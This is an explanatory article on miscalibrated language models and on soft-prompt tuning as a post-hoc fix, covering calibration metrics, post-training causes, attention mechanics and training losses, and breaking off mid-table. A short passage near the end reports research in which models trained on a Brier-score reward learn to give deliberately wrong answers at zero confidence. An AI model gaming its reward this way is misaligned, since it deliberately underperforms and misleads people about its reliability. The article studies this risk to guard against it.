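# Soft-prompt tuning as a fix for miscalibrated language models that leaves the weights unchanged

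## What does it mean for a language model to be miscalibrated, and what is a post-hoc fix?

A language model is miscalibrated when its confidence in its answers does not match how often they are right. If it gives a thousand answers at 90% confidence, it is overconfident if 700 are right and underconfident if 980 are. Post-hoc calibration is any correction of this confidence made after training, without retraining the model. Soft-prompt tuning is one proposed method. It leaves the model's weights (the numbers set by training, usually billions of them) unchanged and trains a short run of extra input vectors, called soft tokens, which are added to the user's text and bring the model's confidence closer to its accuracy.

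### Confidence and correctness

Calibration needs two numbers for each answer: a confidence p between 0 and 1, and a correctness label y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

If a model is calibrated, 80 of every 100 answers it gives at confidence 0.8 should be right. Calibration describes a set of answers and is separate from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from its confidence which answers to trust.

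The correctness label usually comes from the task, through an answer key, a verified final number, or a unit test for code. Confidence is less straightforward because there are several ways to get it from a language model.

One measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the answer's own tokens. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token, and a function called the softmax turns these logits into probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" is the model's confidence in option B. For a longer answer, the token probabilities are multiplied together. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers often take its T-th root, where T is the number of tokens in the answer. Where only certain answers are allowed, Xie, Liu and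 Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, also divide by the total probability of all the allowed answers.

Free-form answers need something else, since the same fact has many wordings and each takes a share of the probability. Here the usual method is to follow the answer with a second question, "Is this answer correct?", and to read off the probability of "yes":

confidence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

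The model need not write anything further, because the probabilities for the first token of its reply are enough.

The remaining common method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This requires no access to the model's internals, and users of a chat product can see the figure. However, stated figures bunch together. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors*, a 2026 paper on calibrating large reasoning models, found that most of the confidence scores stated by three base models fell on a few high values, with fewer than 5% of responses below 0.5.

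### Four measures and a worked example

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts N answers into M bins of similar confidence, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence over the bins, weighting each bin by the number of answers nₘ in it:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6. If 42 of the first group and 24 of the second are right, the accuracies are 0.70 and 0.60. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are then 0.20 and 0. Expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its group's share of the answers, so ECE = 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

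The Brier score and log loss need no bins. They score each answer separately and take the mean:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Log loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)].

The Brier score of a single answer cannot exceed 1, but log loss has no upper limit. A wrong answer at confidence 0.9 adds 2.3 to the total log loss, and one at 0.99 adds 4.6.

AUROC measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

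AUROC = P(p⁺ > p⁻) + ½ P(p⁺ = p⁻),

where p⁺ is the confidence of the right answer and p⁻ that of the wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The choice of reading can matter a great deal here. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, Xie and colleagues raised the AUROC of the small model Gemma 3 4B from 0.457 to 0.788 merely by dividing by the total probability of the allowed answers.

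The table scores the same 100 answers under three sets of reported confidences.

| Reported confidence | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for sixty answers, 0.6 for forty | 0.12 | 0.246 | 0.728 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 for the same sixty, 0.6 for forty | 0 | 0.222 | 0.636 | 0.55 |
| 0.66 for all hundred | 0 | 0.224 | 0.641 | 0.50 |

Reporting the overall accuracy, 0.66, for every answer brings ECE to zero while throwing away what little the confidences revealed about individual answers. The Brier score and log loss both register that loss, because they are proper scoring rules. A proper scoring rule is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the reported confidence equals the true chance of being correct. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the true chance is q and the report is p, the expected score is

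q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

and only the first term depends on p, so the best report is p = q. The expected log loss, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), also has its minimum at p = q. ECE has no such guarantee. It also depends on the bins: Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, Xie and colleagues ten bins with equal numbers of answers, and figures from the two papers are not strictly comparable.

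### Why deployed models are miscalibrated

Base models, which have only been pre-trained to predict the next token of a huge body of text, tend to be well calibrated, so pre-training is mostly not the source of miscalibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Shifting some probability away from its most likely answer whenever its confidence is 70% would lower the log loss, which is the quantity that pre-training minimises. This change is so simple that good training should already have achieved the improvement. They prove parts of this argument and conjecture the rest. Their experiments support it. Across more than 650 evaluations, base models that answered directly, including small ones, were nearly always well calibrated,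 with confidence measured as the share of 50 sampled answers that agreed in meaning. Base models that first reasoned step by step through mathematics problems were underconfident.

Deployed models then go through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and produce responses that earn high ratings or pass automatic checks. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1. ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.24 for Qwen3 4B and from 0.06 to 0.38 for Gemma 3 4B. The chat template, the markup that divides a conversation into user and assistant turns, raised ECE by another 2.7 points.

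Much of the miscalibration probably comes from training with rewards that depend only on whether an answer is right. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the expected reward in such training is the total probability the model puts on correct responses. Unless the objective also includes something to keep the probabilities spread out, the optimum is to put probability 1 on a single correct response. This does no harm on the training questions, but on new ones the model is also nearly certain of its wrong answers. Qwen3-8B was already badly overconfident before they trained it this way, and the training raised its average confidence on competition mathematics from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured by an ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

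*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) notes that the reward also gives a lucky guess as much credit as a confident right answer, and an abstention as little as a mistake. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, find the same incentive in most benchmarks, which give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that expresses uncertainty. Developers have had little reason to notice the damage to calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

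The experimental evidence that reinforcement learning harms calibration is more mixed than the theory. Xie and colleagues make a similar theoretical case, yet when they gave Qwen3-4B a further round of reinforcement learning, ECE fell slightly, from 0.163 to 0.135. They attribute this to higher accuracy, which by itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. The model had also already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment could not show a calibrated model becoming miscalibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues came closer to testing that by comparing three models of one lineage: a base model, a version fine-tuned on example responses, and a version then trained on pairs of better and worse responses. Only the last was badly miscalibrated. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) likewise reports much better calibration after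 training on examples than after reinforcement learning.

Another cause of miscalibration is that models are more confident in answers presented as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with a candidate answer, placed either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. They then measured the models' confidence that the answer was correct. The same answer received higher confidence in the assistant's turn, by an average of 15.8 points when confidence was read from token probabilities, 18.1 when the model stated a percentage, and 26.8 when it used a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". Each question had four mutually exclusive options, so their confidences should add up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315% in the assistant's turn, depending on how confidence was measured, and between 135% and 243% in the user's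 turn. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 7.6 to 22.2 points. Moving the answer into the user's turn therefore reduces the overconfidence without any training, but does not eliminate it.

A model's measured calibration can depend on how its confidence is read. In the same study, the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B in its chat format had an ECE of 0.11 when confidence was read from token probabilities and 0.41 when the model stated it as a percentage.

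### Maps from old confidence to new

Post-training sometimes inflates a model's confidence without changing its answer. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, compared the predictions read from each layer of a base model and of its post-trained version. Where the two versions chose the same answer, the predictions from their intermediate layers stayed close, but the post-trained version ended with higher confidence. This suggests correcting the confidence itself in such cases.

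*Local Calibration* (2021) describes the standard post-hoc methods as simple functions that map an old confidence to a new one. A developer fits the function on a held-out set of answers already marked correct or incorrect, then applies it to new answers. In the yes/no case, let z = ln(p / (1 − p)) be the logit of the old confidence p, and let σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) be the logistic function, which turns a logit back into a probability.

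- Temperature scaling divides the logit by one fitted number T, so the new confidence is σ(z/T). A T above 1 pulls confidence toward 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes it toward 0 or 1. With more than two possible answers, the method divides all the logits by T before the softmax. The order of the answers stays the same, and so does accuracy.
- Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, and gives σ(az + b).
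- Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, choosing the steps that minimise the squared error. It learns the edges of its bins from the data, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains, where ordinary binning fixes them in advance.

Temperature and Platt scaling are normally fitted by minimising log loss. On the 100 answers above, the best temperature is about 2.5. It lowers 0.9 to 0.71, which is nearly right, but also lowers 0.6 to 0.54, although 0.6 needed no correction. ECE falls from 0.12 to about 0.03. Platt scaling, with a ≈ 0.25 and b ≈ 0.31, gives both groups the right confidence, as does isotonic regression, which assigns 0.70 and 0.60.

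A more flexible map does not always do better on real data, because it can overfit a small sample. Guo and colleagues found that for a 110-layer image classifier, temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression cut it only to 5.0%. Temperature scaling still works on current language models. Luo and colleagues report that, with labelled data, it cut the ECE of the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B from 10.8% to 1.5%, and that of Qwen2.5 14B from 16.7% to 2.3%. Any competing fix has to be compared with results like these. In the yes/no case, though, all three maps give the same new confidence to any two answers that started with the same confidence, which limits what they can repair.

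### Other uses of the word

"Calibration" has two further meanings in work on language models. One comes from quantisation, which saves memory by storing a model's weights at lower precision, for instance in 4 bits each instead of 16. Many quantisation methods run a small sample of text through the model to decide how to round the weights, and engineers call that sample the calibration data, although it has nothing to do with confidence.

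The other meaning comes from few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples. Models then tend to favour certain labels, such as the one that appears most often or last among the examples. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reviews the methods for correcting this. An early one, from 2021, replaces the real input with "N/A", records the probability of each label, and divides later probabilities by those values. If "N/A" gives 0.7 to "positive" and 0.3 to "negative", a review with probabilities of 0.6 for "positive" and 0.4 for "negative" gets adjusted scores of 0.86 and 1.33, so the prediction changes to "negative". These methods aim to choose better labels, and the resulting probabilities may still not match the model's accuracy.

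### Between a map and retraining

The alternative to a post-hoc map is to change the model. Fine-tuning does this by training the weights further on new data. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer parameters. It adds a low-rank update to the weight matrices, meaning one that can be written as the product of two much smaller matrices.

A soft prompt falls between temperature scaling and fine-tuning. As with temperature scaling, the weights stay fixed, and deleting the soft tokens restores the original model. But the soft tokens are trained vectors in the input, which the layers process together with the user's text, so the model's computation changes, as it does with fine-tuning. Two answers that both had a confidence of 0.9 can therefore receive different confidences, which no function of the original confidence alone could achieve. The answers can also change, for better or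 worse, if the soft tokens are present while the model is answering.

The experiments on answer ownership show that moving ordinary text between two turns of a conversation can shift a model's confidence by 15 points or more without changing the weights. In 2025, Zhong and colleagues tried to produce a more useful shift in models quantised to 4 bits by training the input directly.

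## How can a few trained input vectors change a model's confidence?

A language model computes with vectors. A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The embedding layer, a table with one row per vocabulary entry, then replaces each token's number with the matching row, a vector of d values (d is 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B). The rest of the model, a stack of layers called a transformer, can process any sequence of vectors of that size, including vectors that aren't in the table.

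Soft-prompt tuning exploits this by inserting k trained vectors p₁, …, pₖ among the embeddings e₁, …, eₙ of the text. With the soft tokens at the front, the transformer receives

p₁, …, pₖ, e₁, …, eₙ

and processes the whole sequence with its usual weights. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated*, inserted 256 soft tokens. At d = 4,096 that makes 256 × 4,096 = 1,048,576 trainable numbers, against about 8 billion weights, or 0.013%. At 16 bits each they take up 2 MB, while the weights need about 4 GB even at 4 bits.

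Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) introduced this form of the method in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, to improve accuracy on particular tasks rather than calibration. They used T5, a family of models in which one network encodes the input and another generates the output. At 11 billion parameters, prompt tuning matched fine-tuning all the weights on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, but smaller models did worse with soft prompts than with fine-tuning. A five-token soft prompt for the largest model contains only 20,480 numbers, so one frozen copy of the model can serve many tasks, each with its own prompt, even within a single batch of requests.

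### The training loop

Training starts from some initial set of soft tokens and repeats four steps:

1. Insert the current soft tokens into a training example and run the model forward to get its output probabilities.
2. Compute a loss, which measures how far the output is from a target. The choice of loss largely decides whether calibration improves.
3. Work backwards through the layers with the chain rule to find the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each number in the soft tokens.
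4. Move the soft tokens a small step against the gradient, and leave everything else alone.

In symbols, the last step is pᵢ ← pᵢ − η · ∂L/∂pᵢ, where L is the loss and η sets the size of the update. Optimisers such as AdamW, which Zhong and colleagues used, also adapt the update to each number's recent gradients.

In the third step, the frozen weights determine how a small change in a soft token affects the output. Training therefore needs a full backward pass through the model, even though it updates only the soft tokens.

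### What soft tokens do in an attention layer

Attention is the only operation in a standard transformer that moves information between positions, so soft tokens can affect the text only through attention. Each layer has several attention heads. In each head, fixed matrices turn the current vector at every position into a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query q at one position with the key kⱼ of each position j that it can attend to, and returns a weighted average of the values vⱼ. Without soft tokens, its output is

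h = (1/A) Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √dₕ) and A = Σⱼ aⱼ.

Here dₕ is the length of the query. Now add soft tokens with keys κᵢ and values uᵢ. They contribute terms to both the weighted sum and the total weight:

h′ = (Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ + Σᵢ bᵢuᵢ) / (A + B), where bᵢ = exp(q·κᵢ / √dₕ) and B = Σᵢ bᵢ.

The first sum equals A·h. Writing λ = B / (A + B) for the share of attention that goes to the soft tokens gives

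h′ = (1 − λ) h + λ Σᵢ (bᵢ/B) uᵢ.

He, Ma and colleagues derived this identity in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021). The new output is a mix of the old output and the soft tokens' values. Both λ and the weights bᵢ/B depend on the query, which carries what the model has computed so far about the text at that position. The same soft tokens can therefore have a large effect on one question and almost none on another.

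In a toy case, the head outputs a single number, the logit of the model's confidence. The model starts with a confidence of 0.9 (a logit of 2.20) on each of two questions, and the soft tokens' average value is −2 for both. If λ is 0.5 on the first question, the logit falls to 0.10 and the confidence to 0.52. If λ is 0.1 on the second, the logit falls only to 1.78 and the confidence to 0.86. Temperature scaling with T = 2 would lower both confidences to 0.75.

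In a real model the mixing happens in every head of every layer, and from the second layer on, h already includes the effects of earlier layers. The result can therefore depart far from a simple map, as in two examples that Zhong and colleagues print from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Before tuning, a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B stated a confidence of 0.25 in a right answer and 0.5 in a wrong one. After tuning, it stated 0.5 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. Temperature scaling could not have produced this, because it preserves the order of confidences and leaves 0.5 unchanged at any temperature. Because the two examples were selected, they don't show how often such reversals happen.

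Soft tokens can also change how a model reports information it already largely has. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, trained 32 soft tokens to make frozen models rate chatbot replies from 1 to 5 as human annotators had. Given a short written rubric, Llama 3.1 8B used the toxicity scale partly upside down. Its agreement with the annotators was −0.54 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and reversing its ratings would have raised this to 0.39. The soft tokens raised agreement to about 0.75. But a longer written guideline reached 0.64 without training, so ordinary text could produce much of the improvement. Janusko and colleagues could not tell whether the soft tokens added information or only reorganised what the model already had.

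Prefix tuning, a related method that Li and Liang proposed in 2021, trains the keys κᵢ and values uᵢ directly and separately for each layer. In prompt tuning, the frozen weights compute the soft tokens' keys and values from the trained input vectors. Prefix tuning is more flexible but needs more parameters. In a model with 32 layers and full-width keys and values, 256 prefix positions take 2 × 32 × 1,048,576 numbers, about 67 million.

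### Before the question or after the answer

Most current language models use causal attention, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The location of the soft tokens therefore determines which positions they can affect.

Soft tokens in front of the question can affect every later position, including those where the model writes its answer. Zhong and colleagues' loss formula puts the soft tokens after the question, while their algorithm puts them before the whole input, but both places come before the answer. Tuning raised the accuracy of a 4-bit Mistral 7B on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 55.5% to 71.7%, and lowered the accuracy of a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU from 66.7% to 64.9%. Part of any gain in calibration may therefore come from higher accuracy alone.

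Soft tokens placed after a finished answer can change only what the model produces next, such as the probability of "yes" or a stated percentage. In *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2023), Chen, Yoon and colleagues put one soft prompt before the question to improve the answer and another after the answer to judge it. The second prompt adds little work because the model can reuse its stored computations for the question and answer. Soft tokens at the front can also leave the answer unchanged if a developer generates the answer without them and inserts them only for the confidence question, but the model then has to process the question and answer again.

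A soft token's position also determines what information it can hold. In a causal model, soft tokens at the very front of the input can't attend to the question, so their keys and values are the same for every input at every layer. Their effect varies only through the later positions that attend to them. Soft tokens placed after the answer can attend to both the question and the answer, so their keys and values differ from case to case. (In T5's encoder, where attention runs in both directions, even soft tokens at the front can attend to the question.) *On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning* (Oymak, Rawat and colleagues, 2023) analysed a simplified one-layer model in which the trained prompt supplies the query. Within a few steps of gradient descent, the prompt attended more to the few input tokens that carried information about the label and less to the noise. In a causal model, only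 soft tokens that come after the text can select parts of it in this way.

Trained input vectors may be able to draw on a confidence estimate that the model already forms. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that Gemma 3 27B estimates its confidence before it is asked to. They gave the model a question and its own answer, followed by a line break and then a request to rate its confidence. Adding a "high confidence" or "low confidence" direction to the model's internal vector at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. The same intervention one token later had no effect. At the final position, where the model produces its rating, the effect peaked in layers 30 to 35.

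Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the line break held confidence and not just the content of the answer by replacing its internal vector with the one from another question. A vector from a low-confidence case lowered the rating in a high-confidence case, and a vector from a high-confidence case raised the rating in a low-confidence one, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between cases with similar confidence had much less effect. The stored estimate also explained differences in stated confidence that the probabilities of the answer's tokens did not.

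These experiments changed internal vectors directly instead of using soft prompts, but they give a reason to place soft tokens after the answer, where the tokens could attend to the stored estimate and adjust how the model reports it. Soft tokens placed before the question can still affect how the model forms the estimate and how later positions use it.

### How many soft tokens, and where they start

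The attention formula suggests that the best number of soft tokens depends on the length of the text. If every position received the same score, k soft tokens would get a share λ = k / (k + n) of the attention, where n is the number of tokens in the text. With 256 soft tokens, that share is 72% for a 100-token question and 6% for a 4,000-token text. Real scores are far from equal, but Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, argue that prefix tuning does poorly on modern models because a long prefix takes attention away from the input, while a long input reduces the prefix's influence. If so, soft tokens trained on short questions could lose much of their effect after a long chain of reasoning.

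Attention to the trained vectors can be weak even on short inputs. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *All You Need is One*, averaged the attention over all heads in the encoder of T5-Base, with ten trained vectors at each layer. The trained vectors attended mostly to one another and interacted little with the text. An average can hide a few heads where the interaction is strong, and T5-Base is small and old. Still, their remedy fits the formula. They used a single trained vector per layer and added the average of the current input's vectors to it, so that it varied with the input. This improved task performance.

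Experiments give no general rule for how many soft tokens to use. Lester and colleagues found only marginal gains beyond 20 and slight harm beyond 100 in larger models. Their largest model did well with just one. For calibration, Zhong and colleagues tested 128, 256 and 512 soft tokens on Mistral 7B with CommonsenseQA. When confidence was read from the probability of "yes", the Brier score was best at 256 tokens (0.240, compared with 0.299 at 128 and 0.276 at 512). When the model stated its confidence, the score improved with each increase in length, from 0.313 to 0.303 to 0.285.

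Training can start from random numbers, the simplest choice, or from copies of the embeddings of real words, which it then adjusts. Janusko and colleagues copied an instruction to rate the reply from 1 to 5, repeating it until it filled all 32 positions. This generally worked better than random values for the Llama models, while random values worked slightly better for Qwen 3.5 9B. In Lester and colleagues' experiments, the choice mattered for small models but made no difference at 11 billion parameters. Zhong and colleagues started from an instruction to read the question carefully and answer accurately and concisely, which did not mention confidence.

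The vectors' starting values can affect the output even without training, so a fair test has to separate the two effects. Janusko and colleagues did this by inserting untrained random vectors. Some of these improved models that had been giving nearly every reply the same confidence rating, apparently just by disrupting that pattern. The results varied widely from one random draw to the next, and trained soft tokens did better in nearly every condition. For a soft prompt that starts from text, the matching control is the same text given as an ordinary instruction.

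Inspecting the trained vectors reveals little about what they do. Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary entries closest to each soft token and often found groups of related words, such as "technology", "technologies" and "technological". But those words made little sense when read in order across the prompt.

### What soft prompts cost

Unlike temperature scaling, soft-prompt tuning requires access to the model's weights, to compute gradients, and a way to feed vectors into the model in place of text. Someone who can only send the model text therefore can't use this method.

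Training fits on one large graphics card, but quantising the model can slow training and does not always save memory. Zhong and colleagues report that training with an unquantised model ran at 10 examples per second and used up to 23.3 GB of memory. Storing the weights in 4 bits with bitsandbytes, a common method, reduced memory to 13.7 GB and speed to 6 examples per second. With GPTQ, another 4-bit method, training ran at 4 examples per second and used 24.6 GB, more than with the unquantised model.

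256 soft tokens occupy 256 positions of the context, more than many exam questions do. If they always come first, the model can process them once and reuse their keys and values for all later requests, but every new token still has to attend to them. If they come after the answer, the model has to process them again each time, because their keys and values depend on the text before them.

Each model also normally needs its own soft prompt, because the vectors' effect depends on the weights that process them. Models with different embedding sizes cannot use the same vectors at all. Janusko and colleagues trained a separate prompt for every combination of model and rating task, and did not test whether a prompt would work on another model. *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* (2026) cites earlier work in which soft prompts did transfer between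 models and tasks, but those results concern task performance rather than calibration. A calibration prompt has to match the errors in a model's confidence, which can change whenever a developer retrains or requantises the model.

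## What should the soft tokens be trained to minimise?

The loss used to train the soft tokens determines what kind of confidence the model reports. ECE is a poor training target, even though it is usually the number a developer wants to bring down.

### Why not ECE itself?

ECE jumps when an answer crosses from one bin to another. Take a right answer at confidence 0.79 and a wrong one at 0.81, with a bin edge at 0.80. Each is alone in its bin, the gaps are 0.21 and 0.81, and ECE is 0.51. If the right answer moves up to 0.81, the two share a bin with mean confidence 0.81 and accuracy 0.5, and ECE drops to 0.31. Gradient descent can't exploit that drop, because a gradient describes only small changes within the current bins. Within them, ECE is

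ECE = (1/N) Σₘ |Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)|,

where the inner sum runs over the answers in bin m. Its derivative with respect to any single confidence is +1/N in an overconfident bin and −1/N in an underconfident one. Training therefore pushes down the right and wrong answers in an overconfident bin equally hard.

ECE also favours uninformative confidences. Reporting the overall accuracy for every answer brings it to zero, as in the worked example of the first section. More generally, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that replacing all of a model's confidences with their average never raises its measured ECE, whichever answers turn out to be right, because the absolute values of the bins' sums add up to at least the absolute value of the total. In their example, the true chances of being right are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A model that reports these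 chances exactly almost never repeats a number, so if ECE groups only identical confidences, each answer forms its own group and ECE is at least 1/3. On a large sample, a model that always reports 0.5 has an ECE close to zero, and one that always reports 0.51, which is slightly miscalibrated, also has a lower ECE than the model that reports the true chances.

Wider bins reduce this penalty on honesty but don't remove it. According to *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025), an honest model's sampling error with n answers in m bins is of order √(m/n), while a model that always reports the same confidence puts every answer in one bin and has an error of order √(1/n). With 15 bins, the honest model's error would be roughly four times as large.

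A forecaster can deliberately lower its ECE by giving forecasts it knows are wrong, as *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) explains. Suppose 100 fair coin tosses give 54 heads. Forecasting 0.5 for each toss leaves a gap of 0.04. If the forecaster then also gives 0.5 to eight events that are certain not to happen, it has 54 successes in 108 forecasts, and ECE is exactly zero. Gradient descent on a fixed set of labelled answers could in principle find a similar solution.

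Hartline and colleagues construct a calibration measure without these faults. They draw a random boundary between 0 and 1, sum pᵢ − yᵢ separately for the confidences on each side, and add the squares of the two sums. The measure is the average of this total over all boundaries, divided by N². Its expected value is lowest when the confidences equal the true chances, and a small change in confidence changes it only slightly. On a single answer it reduces to (p − y)², the Brier score, whereas ECE reduces to |p − y|. Zhong and colleagues updated their soft tokens after each example, so training on ECE in the same way would mean training on absolute error, which has its own serious flaw.

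### Proper losses for "yes" and for "73%"

Log loss and the Brier score are both proper and need no bins, but they produce different gradients. When confidence comes from the question "Is this answer correct?", let z be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", so that p = σ(z). The derivatives with respect to z are

- log loss: p − y
- Brier score: 2(p − y) p(1 − p).

When a model gives a wrong answer with confidence 0.99, the gradient with respect to the logit is 0.99 under log loss and about 0.02 under the Brier score. Log loss therefore corrects confident mistakes, the typical failing of post-trained models, most strongly, while the Brier score hardly changes them at first. However, log loss responds just as strongly when an answer is mislabelled. Zhong and colleagues marked answers by exact match and by overlap in short word sequences, which can mark a correct paraphrase as wrong.

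Log loss also needs no special code. A developer can use ordinary next-token training, with "yes" as the target after a right answer and "no" after a wrong one. For a right answer the loss splits into two parts:

−ln P(yes) = −ln p − ln(P(yes) + P(no)).

The term −ln p is the log loss on the confidence. The other term falls as the total probability of "yes" and "no" rises, so minimising it pushes the model to answer in that format without distorting the confidence.

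Stated percentages are harder, because nobody can label a single answer "73%". If a developer used "100" as the target after right answers and "0" after wrong ones, next-token training would teach the model to give "100" a probability equal to the chance of being right. A model that always writes its most likely token would then state 100% whenever that chance was above one half. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods that create a target for each answer, for instance from the model's average accuracy on similar questions or the agreement among repeated samples. An average over similar questions ignores the differences between them, and repeated sampling takes more computation and adds noise.

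Their own solution is a tokenised Brier score. They take the model's probabilities wᵢ for the number tokens 0, 1, …, N, rescale them to add up to 1, and compute

loss = Σᵢ wᵢ (y − i/N)².

This is the average Brier score the model would get if it drew its stated confidence from those probabilities. If the true chance of being right is q, then token i has an expected score of (i/N − q)² + q(1 − q). The expected loss is a weighted average of these scores, so it is lowest when the model puts probability 1 on the token with the lowest score, which is the number closest to q, such as "67" for a chance of 0.667. Rounding changes the confidence by at most 0.005 on a 0–100 scale, and by at most 0.056 on a 0–9 scale where 9 stands for certainty.

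Because of the rescaling, this loss does not train the model to write a number. Li and colleagues added an ordinary next-token loss for Llama 3.1 8B, which otherwise sometimes left out its confidence or repeated itself. Their other two models did well without it. They trained LoRA updates rather than soft tokens, but the loss depends only on output probabilities, so it could also be used to train soft tokens.

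A proper loss can encourage wrong answers if training also changes the answers. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, study models that learn to answer and to state a confidence at the same time. If a model would get a question right 70% of the time, stating a confidence of 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.21. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 gives a better Brier score of 0, so training on the Brier score alone rewards deliberate mistakes. Adding a reward of 1 for each right answer removes this incentive, because trying to answer correctly then earns 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49 on average, while a deliberate mistake still earns 0. With log loss the same reward is not enough, because a deliberate mistake still earns more on any question that the model would get right less than about 65%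 of the time. Tan and colleagues show that such behaviour can arise on practical datasets.

This risk arises only if the soft tokens come before the answer and the model writes new answers during training. If a developer trains them on answers that the model has already written and someone has marked, training can change only the model's confidence.

### The theory behind the 2025 method

Zhong and colleagues base their method on a measure of their own, the upper bound calibration error (UBCE):

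UBCE = P(wrong) · E[p | wrong] + P(right) · (1 − E[p | right]).

A wrong answer contributes its confidence p, and a right answer contributes 1 − p. In both cases that is the distance between confidence and correctness, so UBCE is the mean absolute error:

UBCE = (1/N) Σᵢ |pᵢ − yᵢ|.

Their first theorem is that UBCE is never smaller than the Brier score or binned ECE. The bound holds for the Brier score because |p − y| lies between 0 and 1, so squaring it can't make it larger. For ECE, the absolute value of the sum of pᵢ − yᵢ within a bin is at most the sum of the absolute values |pᵢ − yᵢ|. Adding up the bins and dividing by N gives ECE ≤ UBCE.

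The proof of their second theorem shows that log loss is never smaller than UBCE. Let x be the probability that the confidence gives to the actual outcome, p for a right answer and 1 − p for a wrong one. The absolute error is then 1 − x and the log loss is −ln x. Since 1 − x ≤ −ln x for every x between 0 and 1, the same holds for the averages. Altogether,

Brier score ≤ UBCE ≤ log loss, and ECE ≤ UBCE.

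These inequalities are correct. In the first section's example of sixty answers at 0.9 confidence and forty at 0.6, UBCE is 0.396, between the Brier score (0.246) and log loss (0.728). But lowering the confidence of the sixty overconfident answers to 0.7, which makes the model perfectly calibrated, raises UBCE to 0.444.

The reason is that absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. If the true chance is q and the model reports p, the expected absolute error is

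q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p.

This is a straight line in p, so its minimum is always at one end. The best report is 1 when q is above one half and 0 when q is below it. The next table compares the measures when 70% of the answers are right and the model gives every answer the same confidence.

| Confidence in every answer | UBCE | Brier score | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
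| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

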